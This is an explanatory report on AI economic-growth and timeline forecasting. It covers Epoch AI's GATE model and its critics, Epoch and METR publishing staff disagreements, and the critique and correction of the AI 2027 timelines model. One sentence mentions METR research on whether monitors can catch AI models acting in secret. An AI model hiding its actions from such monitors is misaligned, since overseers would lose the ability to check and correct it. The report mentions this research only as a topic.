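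This looks inconsistent with the bottleneck argument, but the bottleneck limits how large output can get, not how fast it gets there. Putting unlimited digital workers into GATE's formula gives the most that automation can multiply the labour input T:

| Share of tasks automated | Default ρ, displaced workers move | Default ρ, nobody moves | ρ = −5, displaced workers move | ρ = −5, nobody moves |
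|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 346 | 35 | 16 | 1.6 |

With GATE's default settings and 30% of tasks automated, T can grow at most 2.5-fold, which raises output about 1.8-fold if capital stays the same. If output rose that much in three years, it would grow by more than 20% a year. Meanwhile, AI would be taking over more tasks, which would raise the limit on T. GATE can therefore include the economists' bottleneck and still produce growth that most economists consider absurd.

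The last column combines the strongest bottlenecks GATE allows with workers who can't change tasks, and its results are much closer to what the sceptics expect. Even with 90% of tasks automated, labour input rises by only 60%. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of ρ, for which there is little evidence. *GATE* takes its default from published economy-wide estimates, equivalent to elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. The critic of Barnett's essay cited studies of how industries use one another's products, in which some elasticities are close to zero.

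Potlogea and Ho did not believe the model's default results either, and called its 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely. They described three optional additions meant to lower growth. The first makes research less rewarding, as when a company can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries. The second makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, and it became explosive around full automation.

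They wrote that these results made them think explosive growth was possible in a wider range of circumstances, because bottlenecks slowed growth less than they had expected. The results also made them think the world might be investing far too little in AI. The planner in GATE would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, half of what the world's workers earn in a year, because automating their work sooner is worth so much.

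The second update is hard to defend. Potlogea and Ho could not explain why real investors were spending so much less than the model's planner. The research and uncertainty options together cut the planner's initial AI spending only from 24% of world output to about 15%. In the first quarter of 2026, even after a boom, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something they know about, which Potlogea and Ho accept is possible. Because the model is off by a factor of ten on current spending, it isn't strong evidence about unprecedented growth rates.

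The first update is more substantial, though the explosive growth at full automation is close to an assumption. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, and economists who assume the same reach a similar result. Restrepo (2025), for example, finds that computing power drives growth once AI can do all economically valuable work. GATE's fast growth at 30 or 40% automation is more informative, but it depends on ρ and on businesses using AI as soon as it is good enough.

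Potlogea and Ho concluded that people should be confident neither that explosive growth will happen nor that it won't. For example, they considered it overconfident to put the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%. They were "increasingly puzzled" by the confident sceptics who, they wrote, dominate economics. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, so someone could accept both his number and their conclusion.

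### Two reviews and an objection from outside

Epoch AI asked people on both sides of the argument for reviews and published them on its website. The economist Ben Golub called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He liked its distinction between better chips, which help only the machines that contain them, and better software, which improves every machine at once. He also praised it for taking bottlenecks seriously, "very much unlike many discussions by technology leaders".

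Golub's main worry about the predictions was that GATE holds ρ constant. An AI that does routine work may make experienced staff more valuable at first and later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI could change completely within the period GATE simulates. Golub also disliked the description of AI as "labor accumulation", because it is software and hardware that accumulate, and these can run AI workers when needed. He wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, and he wanted a fuller discussion of the new jobs that might appear as old ones disappear.

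Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected from the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, based on about three hours' reading, he wrote that GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. When he ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario, the results were much less aggressive than his own median expectation.

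The published paper addresses some of Golub's points in its text. A footnote defends "labor accumulation" as a metaphor chosen partly for simplicity, and the limitations section acknowledges that a single constant ρ is too crude, citing a paper Golub had recommended on changing relationships between people and AI. This looks like a response to him, but his review is undated, so it isn't certain which came first. The equations still use a constant ρ, which Golub had not asked Epoch to change in this version.

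Epoch did not resolve Greenblatt's central objection. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE can't represent AI rapidly improving its own software without the whole economy growing at absurd rates, over 1,000% a year. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, and including it would make growth even faster. In December 2026, Epoch AI's documentation still left the addition of such progress to "future versions".

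Golub argues that the economy may not respond to AI as the formula assumes, while Greenblatt argues that AI itself may improve much faster. Because these are different problems, both critics could be right, and the errors may not cancel out. Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from having critics on both sides, but for this reason they shouldn't take much.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more practical problem when GATE came out. He did not object to the headline result, because he finds very high growth plausible if AI keeps improving and people stay in control of it. But he worried that a model without regulatory, legal and social frictions couldn't answer the question he thought most useful, which was what to expect if AI does not take off. For example, a hospital may be forbidden to replace a doctor with an AI that can do the job, and none of GATE's optional additions covers such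 a restriction. Epoch had already acknowledged this gap in the paper, listing rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges among possible later additions.

Epoch AI also says that GATE's outputs are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts". They depend on the model's assumptions, and Epoch recommends using them for general patterns, not exact numbers. This is a fair description of any economic model, but the launch announcement had repeatedly described what GATE "predicts", and two of GATE's builders had publicly changed their beliefs because of it. Despite this disclaimer, AI Frontiers included a 2025 Epoch model of world output, presumably GATE, in its chart of competing forecasts.

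### After GATE

Economists' objections did change how Epoch models the future. Potlogea and Ho say they tried to account for the sceptics' arguments, including Baumol effects and the benefits of research that companies can't capture, and GATE has an equation for each. They accepted that bottlenecks belong in the model, but they used the sceptics' ideas mainly to argue against the conclusion that bottlenecks are strong enough to keep growth near its historical rate.

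Leading growth economists haven't accepted that argument. Charles Jones of Stanford discussed GATE with Epoch before its release. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he still compares production to a chain with weak links, and argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has replaced the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he argues this while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. Jones and Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to 70 years of American automation. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the model projects output only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in output perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

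Jones's models and GATE share the basic mechanism, so the dispute is now largely about how much the weak links limit growth and how soon AI replaces them. Some economists have begun to treat these as open questions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then.

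Epoch's economic work has since shifted towards measurement. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults with the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once passed to a colleague or contractor. Epoch also found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Its researchers calculated that official statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. This gap is larger than the annual effect Acemoglu expects from AI, so GDP figures alone may not show who was right.

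Other Epoch AI work addresses the costs and delays that critics said forecasters ignored. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power will slow because very large data centres take one to three years to build, and sometimes longer. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Ho concede that GDP may be a poor guide to what people care about. They want researchers to estimate, one technology at a time, how long a given number of AI workers would need to develop something such as molecular nanotechnology.

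The clearest concession came from Phil Trammell, now Epoch's head of economics. He had previously worked with Jones at Stanford and been a guest on Epoch's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, to discuss what economic models of AI get wrong. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) identifies a bottleneck that the standard growth models leave out. A million AI researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch's GATE model makes this assumption in its equations for chip and software research.

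Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as technology improves. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it rises slowly enough, growth speeds up once and then stays steady. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, but says nobody has measured the limit properly. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the team size beyond which additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

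## Why do forecasting groups publish disagreements among their own staff?

Trammell's paper, which Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists among its formal reports, questions an assumption that Trammell's own organisation had built into GATE. Epoch and METR publish many internal disagreements like this, and the practice is relevant to two complaints about forecasters. One is that a single number published under an organisation's name hides its staff's doubts. The other is that people who share friends, funders and reading tend to make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues raised this concern about forecasters and AI laboratories, and Witkin complained that flawed research can persuade experts by fitting a story they already accept.

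### Epoch's newsletter

In a review of published timeline models, Epoch AI once pooled the weights that staff members gave to each model, and warned that these did not necessarily reflect anyone's overall beliefs. Its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, instead lets individuals argue for their own views. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a senior researcher at Epoch, promised pieces less formal than a paper but more substantial than a news brief. He wrote most of the early issues and had the longest timelines on the staff.

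In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance of ten years or less. He added that many of his colleagues expected it much sooner.

Erdil's main argument was based on revenue. He estimated that the world pays roughly $20 trillion a year for work that people could do from home, and assumed that AI would be doing all of it when revenue reached that amount. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would get there in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if it kept growing linearly, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more, after inflation, over the next 25 years.

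Under Erdil's method, the forecast for full automation depends heavily on how much growth slows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, all seven take about 26 years. If it falls by 20%, they take 15 years, and if it falls by 10%, just under ten. Erdil thought that any allowance for a slowdown would put full automation decades away, but a reader could accept his method, assume the 10% fall, and get a timeline of about a decade.

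He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development through better software without many more chips. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and he expected their jobs to be about as hard to automate as other remote work. He gave a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, progress in AI software would run ten times faster for several months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. He conceded that his arguments on this point were "not very strong".

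A separate calculation supported the figure of 20 years. Erdil expected that AI workers would at first need at least as much computation as human brains. If chip prices kept falling at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all the brains in the world.

That March, Erdil and Matthew Barnett had compared their timelines on Epoch's podcast. Erdil's median estimate for the start of sustained economic growth above 5% a year was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Their disagreement was almost entirely about dates. Both expected AI to transform the economy mainly through ordinary work and less through brilliant scientific discoveries. Both also thought the yearly chance of such a change was higher over the next ten years than afterward, because computing power could not keep growing so fast for longer. Barnett said they had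 the same underlying model with different parameters.

Barnett and Erdil chose different parameters because they were impressed by different evidence. Barnett was struck by how quickly AI passed each new benchmark, including a set of graduate-level science questions that went from very hard to nearly solved in about a year. Erdil gave more weight to AI's failures on simple problems. In one puzzle, an AI could pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which held a password worth $3. Finding the password would cost about $5 on average, so the best choice was to open none of the files, but the models usually started opening them.

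Their dates were fairly tentative. On the podcast, Erdil said AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, but in his essay the next month he gave 20 years for almost the same milestone.

In February 2026 another member of Epoch's staff tried to get AI to do parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the three tasks he tried. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each with the AI agents of the time, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result in practice.

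| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild GATE's interactive website | Working site, wrong numbers, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

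For the website, he used METR's trend and expected the time horizon to reach about a day by December, but he thought the task would take a person several days. He found no trend to extend for writing, which is hard to score. He also expected AI companies to concentrate on programming, which employs about five times as many Americans as writing does and pays nearly twice as much. For the third task, he used METR's separate, much lower trend for visual computer use. He did not expect to be out of work in 2029, since he would move on to whatever AI still did badly, but he expected his job to last only "a handful more years" after that.

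Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* followed this up in November with a more formal test, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. That result fits his low probabilities for 2026, but it would fit a forecast of 30% nearly as well.

### METR's Notes

METR publishes its informal work in a separate series, *Notes*. It labels the series "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and directs readers elsewhere for its main research. Most of the notes are by named researchers. The series includes METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon and Barry's March 2026 study of modelling choices. Most of the 20 notes listed by December 2026 are unrelated to doubts about the graph. One is a guide to AI safety laws, and another describes an exercise in which staff pretended to have much better AI. Some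 personal forecasts appear outside the series. For example, Cotra revised her predictions for 2026 on a separate blog.

In July, Thomas Kwa used the series to publish a conclusion that some colleagues rejected. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tried to work out how much more research each of them was getting done. The simplest version of the calculation is

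U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the increase in each researcher's output. With M = 8 and β = ½, U is about 2.8. The answer hardly changes under other reasonable assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. If code and other work are poor substitutes, for example, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else.

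The argument is weakest on whether the extra code is useful. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham calls new work that adds little to research progress "Cadillac tasks". Kwa gave examples from METR itself, including a tool that draws all the links between the tasks in a project. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. If useful code rose only fourfold, the simple formula would give a gain of exactly two. Kwa allowed for such problems and gave a central estimate of about 2.5, but opened the note by saying that others at METR disagreed.

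This disagreement is about how additional code becomes additional research. A longer record of Anthropic's code output would not settle it, because someone would have to measure what the code was worth.

METR's earlier note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), includes a smaller disagreement that affects only the date. Kwa's model has a parameter for how much more efficient AI must become to go from automating 50% of AI research and development to automating 73%, which Kwa put at about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Kwa also gave the range that a colleague, David Rein, preferred, which starts at about eightfold. Rein's range excludes the fastest cases, which makes the forecast later but doesn't change the model's equations.

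### Does this answer the critics?

Publishing dissent answers the complaint about single numbers, at least for people who read the newsletter and the notes. Many others see only the headline figure. METR (2025), explaining how it communicates its findings, accepted that short summaries are necessarily inaccurate, but argued that if it wrote none, people who knew less would write worse ones. That is a good reason to write summaries, though a one-sentence summary is also the most likely to leave out a colleague's objection.

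Readers also can't tell how many people hold each view. Barnett said on the podcast that Epoch ran internal forecasting exercises and that his forecasts were usually among the most aggressive. Readers would learn more from the full set of answers than from a conversation between people at the two extremes.

Publishing staff disagreements is a weaker answer to the complaint about a shared milieu. People in these circles do disagree about dates. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. But Erdil, the sceptic of the three, acknowledged that most people would find even his later figure of 20 years aggressive. He named the economist William Nordhaus as someone who thought AI might need more than a century to transform the world. Epoch's internal debate therefore covered only part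 of the range of informed opinion. It also depended on who worked there, and Erdil and Barnett have both since left.

Colleagues who disagree on one question may still share a view on another that outsiders would dispute. In September 2025 Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Edelman, its head of data, argued on the podcast about whether engineers would still review AI-written code in 2030. Sevilla partly conceded on whether growth in computing power was already slowing, and Edelman on whether office workers would spend their time managing AI. But both thought AI would probably solve a famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, and might settle the Riemann hypothesis within five years. Even Erdil had admitted in March that he had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

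The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take more than two decades to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The agreement inside Epoch could come from following the evidence more closely or from thinking in similar ways, and a published conversation doesn't show which.

There is better evidence of a shared influence at METR. In a survey about AI's effect on the value of people's work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. METR suspects they were thinking of its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Knowing this may well have made their answers more accurate, but it also means that agreement among METR employees is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

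### Critics or convenience?

Neither Epoch nor METR appears to have said publicly that outside critics prompted these formats. Erdil's launch announcement mentions neither critics nor dissent. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's June 2025 account of itself that the staff were split on whether advancing AI would be good for society and that Epoch encouraged them to give their personal opinions. Sevilla presented this as part of Epoch's neutrality and did not credit anyone outside Epoch. The newsletter is also older than most of the criticism. It began in December 2024, before METR published its graph or the AI Futures Project released AI 2027. The first two pieces in METR's series are about whether monitors can catch AI models doing things in secret, which is unrelated to the dispute over time horizons.

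A simpler explanation is that these formats let staff publish quickly. Kwa spent about 15 hours building and writing up the February model. Claude had checked the mathematics in the July note, but no second person had. METR could hardly have issued either as its considered position, and getting colleagues to agree on a shared position would have taken much longer. Kwa's January note responded to critics, but METR had already been publishing notes for five months.

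## What did the AI 2027 authors change after their timeline model was taken apart?

The AI Futures Project also published unfinished work in a hurry, but attached it to a story, AI 2027, that reached about a million people. The story came with five research supplements, and the one on timelines simulated when AI could take over the coding at a leading AI company. In June 2025 a blogger went through that simulation almost line by line. The project's replies are easier to judge than most, because it later published how many months the main corrections moved its forecast.

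### Two routes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People might still have to choose the experiments.

Their first method extends METR's graph. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, and assumes that this horizon is doubling every four and a half months. It stops at the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland's median guess put at ten years of work and Jurkovic's at a month and a half. The method then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast, and shortens the total because AI will help with AI research along the way.

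Ten working years is 20,000 hours, about 16 doublings up from 15 minutes. At four and a half months per doubling, that takes just over six years, not counting any help from AI. Lifland gave this steady growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 50%. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the same 16 doublings take about three years. Both gave the remaining 10% to doublings that get slower.

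Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time until AI can manage tasks that take about a month. It then adds the time AI needs to close a series of gaps between benchmark problems and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. Lifland's median guesses for these gaps added up to about two years at the 2024 rate of progress.

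With Lifland's numbers, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch put their own guesses into the second method and got 2032.

### What titotal found

Titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take

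D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

The infinitely many terms have a finite sum. With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

The Reddit user mambo-12345 had already tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Starting that low adds about 36 doublings, which would take another 13 years at a steady growth rate but only eight months on the superexponential curve.

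Titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful over a short range, but he wanted a reason to choose this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had given several, including that companies used to hold finished models back for months and now release them almost at once. Titotal showed that this counts against the formula, because a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster on a graph of release dates than it was. They had also argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is probably easier than going from one day to two. He doubted it, since an amateur with tutorials can often do a week's programming job, while a year-long job usually takes someone with years of experience. The recent speed-up in METR's data could be a blip, or the start of a faster but steady trend.

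METR's graph had only 11 data points at the time. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were practically the same. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

The model also left out uncertainty in two important inputs. It drew most of its numbers from ranges, but fixed the starting time horizon at 15 minutes and the reduction in doubling time at 10% per doubling. The size of the reduction has a large effect, because the horizon becomes infinite after a period equal to the first doubling time divided by the reduction. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, that takes 7.5 years at a 5% reduction and less than two years at 20%.

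Titotal then ran the simulation backwards. It implied that AI was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of AI's own help with research. Jurkovic estimated in the same document that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. For the second method, the write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code never used it, and each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised because one of its tables had listed the ranges.

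Lastly, the AI 2027 website showed a graph with a steep curve running through METR's results. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve less well. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had meanwhile plotted new AI models on versions of this graph and presented them as weak support for the forecast.

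### The first reply

Lifland had revised the model before the critique came out. The revision is dated 7 May 2025, but it appeared on the website in June without an announcement. It moved the medians of the two methods to February 2029 and March 2030. In his notes, Lifland credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring every change. The largest change was to account for diminishing returns, because the original model had assumed that research doesn't get harder as the easy ideas run out. This added 13 months to the first method. Lifland also gave the 10% reduction a range, which added about a month.

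In titotal's view, the revision made the superexponential curve stranger. Growth could now be steady for a while before turning superexponential, with about a 90% chance that it eventually would. Lifland argued that the case for easier doublings is much stronger for tasks that take many years than for tasks that take a few days.

Within five hours of titotal's post, Lifland replied in the comments on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the public graph did not represent the model, that the argument about release delays had to be removed, and that the RE-Bench part fitted badly with the rest. The project paid titotal $500 for these points under its bounty scheme for critics. Lifland also promised to make clear that AI's help with research makes even the "exponential" case superexponential.

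Lifland disputed the larger criticisms. He thought forecasters should adjust their numbers by judgment when data are scarce, and should include important influences even if they can't yet measure them. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the project's overall median, but later edited his comment to say that it plausibly would.

He also wrote that he would probably not get round to titotal's section on how AI speeds up research, and that the model's speed-up seemed reasonable "intuitively". The most serious mistake titotal exposed turned out to be in this part of the model.

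### A bug worth nine months

AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, months later. It gives the project's views as of early December 2025 and explains why the simulation looked odd when titotal ran it backwards.

The model uses a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. In Lifland's version, this was about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once there was a superhuman coder. He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, that part should have been √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, so the modeled speedup came far too early. For dates before the start, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

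Fixing the bug moved the first method's median back by nine months.

| Version, with Lifland's settings | Median for a superhuman coder, first method |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| Revised mainly on Johnson's suggestions, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| With titotal's correction as well | November 2029 |

The project acknowledges that these two critics account for nearly all of a 27-month shift, with the rest coming from a few small improvements of its own. Johnson, who also received $500, contributed about twice as much of the shift as titotal, whose critique is much better known. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In June, Lifland had said that none of this overturned the conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility. That is still true at 30%, but the original result, taken at face value, made it more likely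 than not.

The AI 2027 team kept the superexponential curve. They now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%, and they offered a better argument for it. Time horizons measure AI against people, so an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, however long, has an infinite 80% horizon. METR's original paper makes the same point. If developers build such an AI at some finite date, AI time horizons must outgrow any exponential curve before then.

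This shows that growth has to become superexponential at some point, but it could stay steady for years and then jump when developers solve some last problem with planning or self-correction. The project accepts that this is conceivable but thinks a gradual change is more likely. It argues that long tasks all depend on the same few skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that improves at some long tasks therefore improves at most of them.

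To estimate this, Lifland compared the difficulty of coding tasks of different lengths, based on his own experience. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in more than five years at a constant 7%, but in 15 months at a constant 30%. This wide range shows how uncertain the most important number is, and Lifland says his comparison isn't strong evidence.

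The project had a good answer to the nanosecond experiment. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is on a much earlier and slower part of the curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, its first doubling would take about 16 years, not four and a half months. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon therefore also has to raise D, the time the first doubling takes. This shows that the formula isn't absurd, but not that D is 4.5 months or that the reduction is 10%.

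METR's later measurements allow a rough check of the two growth assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Steady doubling every four and a half months would have raised that to about 21 hours after 20 months. If each doubling had instead taken 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. METR's highest figure for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. That is closer to the prediction from steady doubling, but METR had changed its tasks by then, and the two predictions differ by only slightly more than one doubling.

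The project also found another bug in the public graph. The code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon, as the caption described. The project apologised and published a corrected version, but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The published curve was higher in 2025 than the timeline model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new AI models would have looked even more impressive beside that path. They would have been stronger evidence of fast progress, but they would also have shown that the typical path had underpredicted them.

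### Was a rough model worth publishing?

Titotal accepted crude models built as an exercise, but he objected to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a short story and promoting it on podcasts. He had since seen people base life decisions on it. He drew six curves that each arguably fitted METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never. He declined to offer his own forecast and recommended plans that would still work if one's expectations about AI were badly wrong.

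The project replied that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years and a lot of money on law school needs some idea of whether AI will soon do lawyers' work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't. The project argued that a model combined with intuition should be better than intuition alone, and that publishing the model lets other people find its faults, as titotal had done. It compared AI 2027 to military war games about Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict a war exactly. It also pointed out that errors of this size are normal in the field. For example, correcting some key estimates in Tom Davidson's earlier, influential model of AI progress had moved its median about ten years closer.

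In the comments under titotal's post, Ben West asked which better model people were supposed to use. Gregory Lewis answered that they could use many models, including ones in which progress stalls, and give AI 2027's model very little weight. Another commenter doubted that a bad model is always better than none, and recalled the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Lifland said he basically agreed about robust plans, but thought they were hard to make without some idea of how likely different outcomes are.

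Lifland's point is strongest when no choice is safe under both short and long timelines. Delaying a house purchase for a few years does little harm if AI turns out to be slow. But a young person who wants to influence AI policy might look for a government job at once if the critical years are near, and spend a decade gaining expertise if they are far off. Hedging between the two could mean doing neither well. That person still needs only a rough probability that the critical years are near, and a simulation with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039 adds little to a careful guess.

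In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the substance of titotal's critique, though he disliked the word "bad" in its title. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty and that the list of gaps was mostly guesswork, and he would have kept something closer to the simpler first method. But he thought titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of physics, and that none of the faults changed the basic findings, "only the price", meaning the date. He considered the date important too, since a superhuman coder in 2035 would be very different from one in 2028.

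Mowshowitz also says Lifland made his revision in response to a draft of titotal's critique, but Lifland himself credits Johnson, and his account is the better evidence.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that predictions of AI doom need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that this was peer review, and that it was working. One of his readers reasonably objected that reviewers normally come before publication, whereas most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it with the errors still in it. The project added a disclaimer to the timelines supplement in December 2025, saying the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and a note on the main website that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, not their median. Both came more than seven months after the story went viral.

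### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, and the model estimates how quickly the AI becomes superintelligent.

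The first stage still extends METR's trend, but computing power and staff no longer grow at their present rates for ever, and researchers can run out of computing power for their experiments. With every number at its median, the old first method had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The new model puts it in December 2031. The project broke the five years down roughly as follows:

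| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments that need computing power | 1 year |
| Other revised numbers, mostly about how horizons grow | 1 year |

The shift traceable to critics is in the first row. Part of it comes from diminishing returns, which Johnson had raised in May. Another part comes from giving AI a smaller effect on research in the years before the superhuman coder, and the bug that titotal exposed explains about half of that reduction. The AI Futures Project presents the other rows as its own improvements. About seven months of the last row comes from new evidence, because METR's 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. The project says better modelling changed its views more than anything that happened in AI that year.

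The new model fixes several of the faults. It no longer uses RE-Bench, and the reduction per doubling is now a range with a median of 8%. Its simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can check whether it fits the past, and an interactive website lets users change the numbers.

But the formula for superexponential growth is the same one that titotal criticized. Lifland tried others and found none that was as simple and matched his intuitions better. The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Kokotajlo switched to steady growth and left his other settings alone, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With METR's faster recent doubling time of about four months, steady growth gave 2030.

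Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, either. Kokotajlo wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years, and was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's graph. He would rather have extended a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, but no good series of measurements existed. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. Lifland's own forecast was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for those shortages and for mistakes he hadn't found yet. He had made a similar allowance in April 2025, and later corrections justified it.

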